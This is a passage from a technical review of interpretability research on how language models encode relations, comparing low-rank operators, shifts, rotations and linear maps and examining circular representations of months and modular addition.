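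Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tested this, but for facts that the prompt supplies. In one of their texts, a table is manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, while a brush is manufactured in China and designed in France. They numbered the entities and relations in order of appearance, so France has the indices (2, 2) because it goes with the second entity and the second relation. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few predictive directions, to predict both indices from the hidden state at each country's name.

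In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. The hidden states formed a grid when plotted along the top two directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. The directions carried over only partly to other subject matter. In a shorter version of the study, Dai and colleagues report that a fit made on one type of text, such as texts about cities, typically explained 45% to 80% of the variation in the indices on another type.

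The small number of directions is partly built into the method, because a linear map that predicts two numbers has a rank of at most 2, however the model stores the information. The interventions are better evidence. Given that table goes with Australia, the model had to say what goes with brush, and it answered "China". When Dai and colleagues shifted the relation index in the hidden state for "Australia" from 1 to 2, the scores moved towards "France", the country where the brush was designed. Disturbing the states within the subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

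The random control is fairly weak, because most random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions may not matter for the task. Disturbing the states along other directions in which they vary a lot would be a harder test. Still, the steering changed the answer in the predicted way, which general damage to the state would not explain.

This subspace encodes where to find the answer rather than the answer itself. The model uses the indices (2, 2) to retrieve a country from the text, but they would be the same if the brush had been designed in Peru, so the model must store the country's identity elsewhere in its hidden states. A few dimensions are therefore enough to select one of a dozen stated facts, but this doesn't show how many dimensions link France to Paris in a model that learned the fact in training.

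### Components shared between relations

The 47 relation matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers in total. To see how far they could compress the collection, Christ and colleagues stacked the matrices into a three-dimensional array, or order-3 tensor, and replaced it with a tensor network, a set of smaller arrays that produce the large one when multiplied together.

In the simpler of the two designs, all relations share one matrix that reduces the subject's vector to a few numbers and another that expands the result to full width. Between these steps is a small matrix that depends on the relation and is a weighted sum of a few shared ones. One of the sizes tested has 100 dimensions for subjects, 100 for objects and 8 for relations. All the operators then have a rank of at most 100, use the same 100 input directions, and mix the same 8 small matrices in different proportions.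 This takes 931,968 numbers, excluding the constants, while storing a separate rank-2 matrix for each of the 47 relations would take 770,048.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters outperformed both the LREs estimated from Jacobians, which had an average faithfulness of 41%, and low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation. The networks had an advantage over the LREs, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers, while each LRE was estimated from eight examples. The networks did much less well on facts withheld from training. On a larger collection of 79 relations, they got 42% of these right, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

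The shared components depend on structure already in the model's vectors, so memorisation can't explain all of the compression. When Christ and colleagues replaced the subjects' and objects' vectors with random ones, small networks could not learn even the training facts.

The relations may share broad properties, such as "country", which Christ and colleagues identified by applying each relation's operator to the subjects of other relations. In the larger collection, this description fits some relations but needs refining for others. Christ and colleagues had expected relations involving age to form a group, but an operator for one was useless for the others. The answers in this group range from "lamb" to years of birth, so a common theme is evidently not enough for an operator to work across relations.

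Relations with the same possible answers don't always group together. The relations about gender all have "man" and "woman" as their answers, but they split into one group covering occupations, university degrees and character traits and another covering the names of actors, athletes, authors and scientists. The operators seem to depend on both the possible answers and how the subject's hidden state expresses the property.

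The operators for adjective antonyms and noun antonyms worked on each other's subjects. A bias towards a few common answers could not explain this, because antonym relations have many different answers. The operators must share something closer to a general way of getting from a word to its opposite.

Christ and colleagues also tested whether a network could produce operators for relations it had not been trained on. It succeeded only when the new relation was so similar to an old one that their operators were nearly interchangeable. If the shared components were general building blocks of relations, new combinations of them should have worked for a wider range of new relations. The finding fits better with the relation-blind lens of Rohweder and colleagues, which predicted how well a relation's LRE would work from what the subject's state already contains.

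### One-to-one relations with many objects

A fairer test of the low-rank hypothesis needs a relation with many subjects, each with a different object, so that the number of answers doesn't force the rank to be low. None of these studies has run this test in a pretrained model, though several come close.

Chanin and colleagues had to exclude one-to-one relations, because a direction for "has Paris as its capital" can't be tested on new subjects when France is the only one. Hernandez and colleagues included them, and their edits worked well for past tenses, superlatives and antonyms with inverses of rank 143 to 243. These ranks are at most 6% of GPT-J's width, but they come from LREs, whose steep spectrum may not be specific to the relation. Each relation also has fewer than a hundred answers, which is too few to need a high rank.

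Arithmetic gives larger one-to-one relations. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", with up to 201 numbers as subjects. It produced operators for additions and subtractions it had not seen, with an average faithfulness of 96%. Ten dimensions were enough to distinguish the 50 relations, which is good evidence for shared components. But the network had 300 dimensions each for subjects and objects, more than the roughly 200 numbers could span, so the experiment couldn't show that any single operator has a low rank relative to its number of objects.

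In theory, a one-to-one relation with many objects can have very low rank. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves this for random pairings of N subjects with N objects. One of its constructions has no MLP and uses a separate attention head for each relation, with 6 log N dimensions per head. Even if the logarithm is to base 2, a million objects would need only about 120 dimensions. The small transformer that recalled 16 relations with a width of 128 used even fewer, averaging eight per relation. But its narrow width forced it to use few dimensions per relation, and a pretrained model with thousands of dimensions is less constrained.

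The theory also poses a problem for the test, because if about a hundred dimensions are enough to distinguish a million objects, a low-rank map could be as accurate as a full rotation even with many objects.

A better measure is how closely the map predicts the object's whole vector. A researcher could fit maps of increasing rank from the present to the past tense of several thousand verbs, then test them on new verbs. If the model rotates the entire state, the predictions should keep improving until the rank reaches the number of dimensions along which the past-tense vectors vary. If the relation is low-rank, they should stop improving well before that.

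## Rotations, shifts and unrestricted maps fitted to the same pairs

A researcher can compare the hypotheses by fitting a rotation, a shift and an unrestricted linear map to the same subject-object pairs and testing which best predicts new pairs. The studies closest to this use word vectors and sentence embeddings, not the hidden states of a model completing a fact.

### Finding the best orthogonal map

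Let the columns of X be the subjects' vectors and the columns of O the objects' vectors, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal map R with the smallest total squared error, ‖RX − O‖². Because R preserves lengths, expanding the square gives

‖RX − O‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖O‖² − 2 tr(RᵀOXᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes this trace as large as possible. If the singular value decomposition of OXᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the trace equals the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the maximum comes when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which gives

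R = UVᵀ

*Rotate2Think* (2026), which uses such a map to improve a model's reasoning, credits this solution to Schönemann (1966).

For example, suppose the subjects (2, 0) and (0, 1) have the objects (0, 3) and (−1, 0), respectively. The matrix OXᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (6, 0), and its singular values are 6 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives a quarter turn. It sends the second subject exactly to its object and the first to (0, 2), one unit short of (0, 3).

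If the second object were (1, 0) instead, the solution would be a reflection. To get a rotation, researchers would have to reverse the direction with the smallest singular value, which raises the squared error by four times that value, here from 1 to 5. With fewer pairs than dimensions, the smallest singular value is zero, so the best rotation and the best reflection fit the pairs equally well.

Such a small sample also leaves R arbitrary in every direction the pairs don't cover. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced their between-language rotations with the solution closest to the identity, the score on new claims changed by less than 0.001.

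Researchers usually subtract the average subject vector before applying R and add the average object vector afterwards. The resulting map is a rotation plus a constant, so its success is not evidence for a pure rotation. It also includes every shift as the special case R = I.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

An unrestricted linear map has the most parameters and will nearly always fit the training pairs best, so the maps can be meaningfully compared only on held-out pairs. Each map also needs suitable regularisation. Standard ridge regression shrinks the linear map towards zero, which penalises it for leaving a vector unchanged, whereas a shift or rotation can do this without penalty. Shrinking the linear map towards the identity instead would make the comparison fairer.

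The comparison should include a baseline that leaves the subject's vector unchanged, because subject and object vectors are often similar already. If their average cosine is 0.8, a map whose predictions have an average cosine of 0.75 with the correct object vectors does worse than this baseline.

Which map is best can also depend on the measure used. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) maps hidden states between models that were trained separately on different languages. Retrieval of the right counterpart rose from 0.2% with unchanged states to 88.7% with a single Procrustes rotation. An affine map and a small neural network had lower mean squared errors than the rotation (0.439 and 0.456, against 0.689) but retrieved the right counterpart less often. According to the paper, this is because these maps can stretch some axes more than others, which reduces the error but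 distorts angles.

The unchanged states did so badly because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. Within a single model, leaving the vector unchanged is a much stronger baseline.

### Word vectors

Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, compared the three kinds of map on GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words appear near each other. For each of 14 relations, Ethayarajh averaged the differences between pairs (object minus subject) to get a shift b. Most relations had fewer than 250 pairs, too few to fit a matrix without overfitting, so Ethayarajh added b to the vectors of 2,000 random words and fitted an orthogonal map and a linear map to reproduce this shift as closely as possible.

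The table shows the share of subjects that each map sent to the right object, for some of the relations and averaged over all 14.

| Relation | Orthogonal map | Shift | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital to country | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| City to state | 0.529 | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Currency | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.467 |
| Opposites | 0.621 | 0.517 | 0.586 |
| Plural verbs | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.733 |
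| Average of 14 | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.798 |

On average, the orthogonal maps were nearly as accurate as the shifts, and their outputs were almost as close to the right answers, with a mean cosine of 0.743 against 0.768 for the shifts. The clearest exception is the relation between cities and states. The gap there can't be explained by many cities sharing a state, because neither kind of map can merge distinct points.

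The result for opposites is only weak evidence for rotations. A shift cannot encode a relation that holds in both directions, but the pairs in this question set run only one way, from a plain word to its negated form, such as "possible" to "impossible", and a shift can encode that. The orthogonal map's lead is also small, since its accuracy corresponds to 18 correct answers out of 29 and the shift's to 15.

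More seriously, the fitted maps contain no information about individual pairs. The average difference b equals the average object minus the average subject, regardless of how the subjects and objects are paired. If Ethayarajh had shuffled the countries among the capitals, all three maps would have been the same. The average also included the test pairs, so the maps depended partly on the correct answers.

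The algebra shows what the fitted maps do instead. Let x̄ be the average of the sampled word vectors and C the average of the matrices xxᵀ. The least-squares solution is then

Ax = x + (w · x) b, with w = C⁻¹x̄

The linear map moves every word in the same direction as the shift, but by a distance that depends on the word. Ethayarajh was surprised that linear maps beat the shifts they were modelled on. Since the two differ only in distance, the advantage must come from letting it vary by word.

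Procrustes fitting finds the best orthogonal map by decomposing a multiple of C + bx̄ᵀ. If the sampled word vectors averaged to zero, the bx̄ᵀ term would vanish and the best orthogonal map would be the identity. An orthogonal map can therefore imitate a shift only because word vectors are not centred on zero.

For example, suppose the sampled words are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the shift b is (0, 1). The best orthogonal map is a rotation by 26.6 degrees. The word (2, 0) goes to (2, 1) under the shift, (2, 2) under the linear map and (1.79, 0.89) under the rotation. Adding the words (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the sample would make its average zero, and both fitted maps would leave every word where it was.

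Ethayarajh's results therefore show that an orthogonal map can replace a shift in this space, but not that the relations themselves are rotations. The study gives no score for leaving the vector unchanged, which matters because the fitted rotation may be close to the identity. Ethayarajh also suggests that a single attention head could represent many word relations. The algebra supports this for the linear map, because the head would only have to write the rank-1 update (w · x)b.

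### Sentence embeddings

Freenor and Alvarez's Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, averages arcs on the sphere. Let the unit vectors n and v be the embeddings of a neutral sentence and its changed version.

RISE first describes the arc from n to v by a tangent vector. This vector is perpendicular to n and points along the shortest path to v, and its length is the angle θ between them:

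logₙ(v) = θ (v − (n · v)n) / ‖v − (n · v)n‖

An orthogonal map R(n) that sends n to a fixed reference direction e₁ then carries the tangent vector into a common frame. Averaging over M training pairs gives a prototype:

p = (1/M) Σ R(nᵢ) logₙᵢ(vᵢ)

To change a new sentence n\*, RISE carries the prototype back to that sentence, giving the tangent vector ξ = R(n\*)ᵀp, and follows the arc that ξ describes:

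v\* = cos‖ξ‖ n\* + sin‖ξ‖ ξ/‖ξ‖

In three dimensions, let e₁ be (1, 0, 0) and let the prototype be (0, 0.6435, 0), which stands for an arc of 36.87 degrees. Let R(n) turn only the plane that contains n and e₁. The table compares RISE with an ordinary rotation of the first two coordinates by the same angle.

| Sentence | RISE | Single rotation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
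| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

The three sentence embeddings are perpendicular to one another, and any single rotation would keep them perpendicular, but RISE's third output is not perpendicular to the first two. RISE learns one tangent vector for each relation, which makes it closer to a shift adapted to the sphere than to a rotation.

The outcome also depends partly on whether R(n) is a rotation or a reflection. Freenor and Alvarez allow either, and in the example a reflection would send (0, 1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two conventions differ in only one component of the tangent vector, so the effect is probably small in thousands of dimensions.

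Freenor and Alvarez tested negation, conditionality (turning a statement into an "if" sentence) and politeness in seven languages. GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each language. They also used two English datasets, BLiMP and SICK. The paired sentences in BLiMP differ in a point of grammar, and the pairs in SICK have labels such as entailment and contradiction. The score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings on held-out pairs. Besides RISE, they tested an average difference that also follows the curve of the sphere, and a single Procrustes rotation for all sentences.

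| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Average difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Single rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE and the average difference performed about equally well, so moving the arcs into a common frame helped little. The single rotation did best on BLiMP but far worse when it was fitted in one language and tested in another. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the rotation hypothesis for these changes.

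Freenor and Alvarez say a single rotation fails because it is too rigid, and conclude that methods that respect the sphere's curvature work better. But a rotation also keeps every point on the sphere, and it is statistically flexible. The largest of their three embedding models has 3,072 dimensions, so a rotation has 4.7 million parameters, compared with about 3,000 for a RISE prototype. A thousand English pairs leave most of the rotation undetermined, and sentences in Thai or Zulu may vary in directions those pairs don't constrain. Repeating the test with the best-fitting rotation closest to the identity would show how much of the failure comes from overfitting.

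Freenor and Alvarez don't report a score for the unchanged sentence, which RISE would predict if p were zero. That score could be high, especially on BLiMP, where the two sentences are nearly the same. They report that RISE scored 13 to 25 times as high as a random baseline, but a random vector in so many dimensions has a cosine near zero with almost any other vector. The ratio is also a poor guide to accuracy, since politeness had the highest ratio in all three models but the lowest average cosine of the three changes.

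The figures for SICK need caution too. The comparison of methods gives RISE 0.84, while the breakdown by embedding model gives 0.62 to 0.74.

They also found that negation looks similar across languages. After moving each neutral sentence to e₁, they averaged the negated embeddings in each language, and the averages had cosines above 0.95 with each other. Part of this similarity is automatic, because a negated sentence usually stays close to the original and so all the averages point largely towards e₁. If each average had a component of 0.8 along e₁ and an unrelated component of 0.3 in another direction, their cosine would already be 0.88.

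Freenor and Alvarez also prove that applying two small changes in either order gives almost the same result, and they treat this as strong evidence for linear representations. But the theorem describes their method rather than the embeddings, and it would hold equally for two meaningless prototypes. Small transformations in any Lie group nearly commute, because exp(A)exp(B) and exp(B)exp(A) differ only by AB − BA and even smaller terms.

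### Paraphrases

*LAG-XAI* fits a single affine map, As + t, from a tweet's embedding s to the embedding of its paraphrase. The 768-dimensional embeddings come from Sentence-BERT, a transformer trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. The study tests the map by measuring how often a true paraphrase pair gets a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different meanings. It also reports the score without the map, using the tweet's original embedding.

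| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Affine map, training pairs | 0.950 |
| Affine map, new topics | 0.771 |
| Unchanged sentence, new topics | 0.841 |

The map fits its training pairs very well, but on new topics it compares sentences less accurately than the baseline. It keeps about 80% of the baseline's advantage over chance, and *LAG-XAI* presents the lost accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability. But the baseline uses no fitted map, so there is nothing in it for the operator to explain.

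*LAG-XAI* also reports that paraphrasing is almost an isometry, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, with the singular values of A differing from 1 by only 0.00025 on average. But this is largely a result of the fitting procedure, which penalises departures from the best Procrustes map, whose singular values are all 1. The penalty has a weight of 5,000, which is large compared with the data. The embeddings have length 1 and there are at most 13,063 training pairs, so their squared coordinates add up to no more than about 17 in an average dimension. With a weight of 100, the average deviation was 40 times larger.

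Two other findings contradict each other. The study reports a rotation angle of 27.84 degrees and a determinant of −0.836, which it interprets as a reflection that reverses logical roles. It computes the angle from the trace of the orthogonal part of A:

θ = arccos((tr R − n + 2) / 2)

Here n is the number of dimensions. An orthogonal map with a negative determinant has at least one eigenvalue of −1, and each of the others contributes at most 1 to the trace. The trace is therefore at most n − 2, so the formula gives an angle of at least 90 degrees.

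A negative determinant would also undermine the Lie-group interpretation. *LAG-XAI* describes paraphrasing as a continuous flow, but the determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the trace of A, which is always positive, so no flow exp(tA) starting from the identity can reach a reflection. The study doesn't compute a generator from its fitted map because, it says, matrix logarithms take too much computation in 768 dimensions. Instead, it uses the main directions in which paraphrases differ from the originals. These are vectors, whereas the generator of a rotation is a skew-symmetric matrix. The amount of computation need not have been an obstacle, since it grows with the cube of the width for a matrix logarithm, as it does for the singular value decompositions that the study already performs.

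The same map reportedly detected 95.3% of false answers in a set of language-model hallucinations, based on how far they fell from the map's predictions. However, the study's 10% false-alarm rate came from the tweets, not from correct answers of the same type. In one example, the correct answer was "yes" and the false one was a full sentence about two Chinese districts. Embeddings of such different texts would probably be far apart even if the sentence were true.

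### Comparing two domains without fitting a map

Cowley and colleagues fit no map, which avoids overfitting. Their main example is the relation between descriptions of water and temperatures, such as "boiling water" and 100 °C. They represent each concept by the average hidden state over texts that express it, minus the average over texts that don't, scaled to length 1. The texts about water never mention a numerical temperature.

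They call the difference between a colder and a warmer concept a move. For 18 water words, they computed the similarity between every pair of 49 moves, did the same for the matching moves between Celsius temperatures, and compared the two similarity rankings. If the change from icy to boiling water resembles the change from cold to hot water more than it resembles the change from cool to warm water, the same should hold for the corresponding temperatures.

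In a middle layer of gemma-2-2b-it, the rank correlation was 0.62. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels, it averaged 0.31 and was below 0.41 in 95% of the shuffles. The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share an endpoint are similar under any labelling. Fahrenheit temperatures gave almost the same results.

The matching moves had an average cosine of only 0.07. This is strong evidence against a shift, because adding the same vector to every water word would leave the differences between them unchanged, giving a cosine of 1. The low cosine is compatible with a rotation, which can map one set of directions to a set perpendicular to it.

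Whether the similar arrangement is evidence for a rotation depends on how closely the two domains agree. Suppose that every inner product matched exactly, so that sᵢ · sⱼ = oᵢ · oⱼ for all pairs. The squared length of a weighted sum of subject vectors depends only on these inner products:

‖Σ cᵢsᵢ‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼ (sᵢ · sⱼ)

A weighted sum of object vectors therefore has the same length as the sum of subject vectors with the same weights. So we can consistently send each sum Σcᵢsᵢ to Σcᵢoᵢ without changing any lengths, and complete the map with any orthogonal map on the remaining dimensions. Equal inner products guarantee an orthogonal map from the subjects to the objects. If only the inner products between moves match, the map is orthogonal plus a constant. Murphy and Brostow use the same equivalence to argue that two models that learned identical relations among concepts could differ only by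 a rotation.

Agreement in rank order is much weaker. Let one domain have concepts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and another at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The angles between their moves are as follows:

| Moves compared | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd, and 2nd to 3rd | 45° | 90° |
| 1st to 2nd, and 1st to 3rd | 27° | 63° |
| 2nd to 3rd, and 1st to 3rd | 18° | 27° |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. But the angles differ, so no rotation takes one domain to the other, even with a change of scale. An affine map could do it exactly. Cowley and colleagues found a correlation well below 1, and they compared cosines, which ignore the lengths of the moves. Their result would fit a rough rotation, an affine map that keeps only the dimensions related to temperature, or a curved map.

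They found the same type of agreement for three metaphors, including arguments as war, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise". The main results also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The evidence for professions was weaker. Matching roles such as doctor and lawyer, or patient and client, gave a significant result for only 2 of 10 pairs of professions, but the test had little statistical power because each profession had only six roles. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that a model uses the similar arrangement to get from one domain to the other.

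### Lie-group predictions

No published study appears to have tested a prediction specific to Lie groups on relation operators inside a language model. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) proposed invertible matrices for relations that form a group, but left finding such relations to future work. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, examined the orientation of groups of hidden states in Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, and found it more consistent when the tokens had a real relation to each other. Orientation depends on signs, which both stretching and rotation preserve, so this result cannot distinguish between the two.

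Online forums don't seem to contain a test either. The closest post, *Adapters as representational hypotheses* on LessWrong, is about fine-tuning methods. It notes that orthogonal and low-rank methods overlap, because a short chain of reflections belongs to both.

A direct test would need a relation that comes in steps of different sizes, such as differences in temperature. A researcher could fit a rotation R to pairs of temperatures 10 degrees apart, find a generator A with exp(A) = R, and check whether exp(A/2) predicts pairs 5 degrees apart. Predicting pairs 20 degrees apart would not be enough, because any matrix can be applied twice. The generator is not unique, since turning a plane by 30 or 390 degrees gives the same R, but halving those turns gives different rotations, of 15 and 195 degrees. The researcher would therefore have to fix a rule in advance, such as always taking the smallest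 angle. They would also need to compare the prediction with both an ordinary half-shift and the unchanged vector.

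## Cyclic concepts and modular arithmetic

Months and days of the week are a natural place to look for rotations because they repeat in equal steps. Suppose the vectors for the twelve months lie 30 degrees apart on a unit circle, with December at 0 degrees and January at 30. November is then at 330 degrees, or about (0.87, −0.5). "Four months later" is a rotation of 120 degrees, which takes November to 450 degrees. This is the same as 90 degrees, so the result is (0, 1), the vector for March.

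The same turn works for all the other months, and if exp(A) is the one-month turn, this one is exp(4A). A shift can't encode this relation, for the same reason that it can't encode opposites. Twelve one-month shifts would have to add up to zero, so each one would have to be zero.

If a model represents the months as evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order, then some rotation takes each month to the next, whether or not the model uses that rotation. Showing that the network moves between concepts by rotating therefore requires evidence beyond their circular arrangement.

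### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found such circles through a general search using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because a circle needs two dimensions, an autoencoder tends to cover it with several similar dictionary vectors. Engels and colleagues grouped similar vectors and tested whether each group's contribution to the hidden state splits into simpler parts that are independent or never active together. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how strongly they resisted such a split. The group for weekdays ranked 9th, years of the 20th century 15th, and months 28th. Viewed along the right two dimensions, each of these groups formed a circle in calendar order.

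They then gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the other two models use their circular representations, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the day or month. They replaced the circular part of the hidden state with the point for a different day or month and set everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state. They also tried points well inside or outside the circle, and Mistral's answers suggested that it determines the day from the angle. Phrases such as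 "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

So later layers read the day from the circle. How they combine it with the duration is still unknown. A model that read the day from its angle and then looked up the answer in a table of days and durations would respond to these interventions in the same way.

### Why circles arise

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to the statistics of text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from such co-occurrence counts, and the main dimensions of their vectors correspond to the top eigenvectors of a matrix of normalised counts.

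The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. The matrix has these rows:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is the previous one shifted one place, so the matrix is circulant. Sines and cosines are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. The constant eigenvector doesn't distinguish the seasons. Among the others, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) share the largest eigenvalue. Using each season's entries in these two vectors as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle, and a quarter turn takes each season to the next.

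With twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. The association between months falls off smoothly with distance, so the once-a-year wave is the strongest and the months form a circle in the top two dimensions. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all counts of months appearing together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and a few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months.

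In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the theory on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average association for each interval predicted the associations of individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the main plane, close to the 30 degrees the theory predicts. They also extended the theory to symmetries in which the order of operations matters. In Bach's chorales, the statistics of chords stay roughly the same when every chord moves up or down by the same interval, or when an inversion swaps major and minor chords. They used this symmetry and the average associations to predict the arrangement of the chords' vectors with a cosine of 0.98.

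Word-embedding models are much simpler than transformers, but *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified version of a transformer's last layer. It treats the unembedding rows and the final hidden states as free variables that must reproduce the target next-token probabilities without growing too large. If moving every weekday forward by one leaves the set of target probabilities unchanged, then in the best solution the dot product of two weekdays' unembedding rows depends only on the number of days between them. Several open models, including a version of Mistral 7B, show this pattern approximately.

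For the rotation hypothesis, the pattern of dot products between days matters more than the visible circle. If the dot products depend only on the interval between days, moving every day forward by one preserves all of them, which guarantees that a single orthogonal map takes each day's vector to the next day's. This would be true even if all seven days were equally far apart, in which case no two dimensions would stand out and no circle would be visible. The circle appears when the association between days declines smoothly with distance, because the slowest wave then dominates and the vectors vary mainly along a small number of dimensions.

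This explanation also weakens the case that a circle in a model's representations is evidence that the model computes with it. Word2vec-style vectors for the months form a circle, although the model that learns them never calculates a date. A language model's month vectors could form a circle for the same reason, even if the model never rotates them to do modular arithmetic.

### Addition modulo 113

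The best evidence that a network computes with rotations comes from a transformer small enough to analyse in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these pairs. It learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

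The trained network places each number on five circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers then combine the positions of a and b according to two trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Together, these rotate the point for a by the angle wb. Adding b is therefore a rotation, but the network doesn't store a separate matrix for each b. It approximates the products of the two numbers' coordinates each time it computes a sum.

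The output layer scores every candidate answer c by cos w(a + b − c), the dot product of the points for a + b and c. One circle would not separate the candidates well. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1, because 8 × 14 = 112 is nearly a full circle of 113. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer scores 1.40 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

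This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The matrix that maps the 512 MLP neurons to the scores has a rank of about 10, with two dimensions for each circle. Nanda and colleagues found that removing everything outside these ten directions from the neurons' activity halved the network's loss, while removing the ten directions themselves made the network do worse than guessing. This evidence covers both the circles and the calculation on them, unlike the evidence from days and months. But the network is tiny and learned only one task, for which rotation is a natural solution.

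Even in networks this small, circular representations are compatible with more than one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. The rotation method is called the "Clock", and one alternative is called "Pizza". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, point to work in which Pizza networks start from the half-angle w(a + b)/2 and then double it. The half-angle is easy to compute because the midpoint between the points for a and b lies in that direction or the opposite one. A Pizza network therefore has the same circles as a Clock network but adds the numbers without rotating the point for a by b's angle.

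The opposite mistake is to miss a rotation because the points are in an unexpected order. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had found a less tidy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we place these numbers 60 degrees apart on a circle in this order, multiplying by 2 is a turn of 120 degrees. It takes 6 to 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. In this order, the network's embedding needs only a few frequencies, as in networks trained on addition.

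### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition forms a finite group, a finite set of operations that we can combine and undo. In some other groups the order of operations matters, as when turning a square by 90 degrees and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. A representation of a group assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). For modular addition, these matrices can be rotations of a circle.

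*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalises the work of Nanda and colleagues to such groups. On this account, the network represents a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so the score for modular addition is the same as before, apart from the factor of 2.

The matrices that represent any finite group are orthogonal in suitable coordinates, so a network that multiplies these matrices will seem to support the rotation hypothesis whichever group it learns. Because the orthogonality comes from having reversible operations on a finite set, it is little evidence of which maps a network would tend to use for other relations.

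Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these networks compute several partial facts about the answer and select the only element that fits them all, without ever multiplying matrices. For example, November is month 11, and adding 4 gives 15, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. March, month 3, is the only month with both remainders. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced months, which is a coset of a subgroup. Since 113 is prime, addition modulo 113 has no useful subgroups, so the coset account makes no predictions about it.

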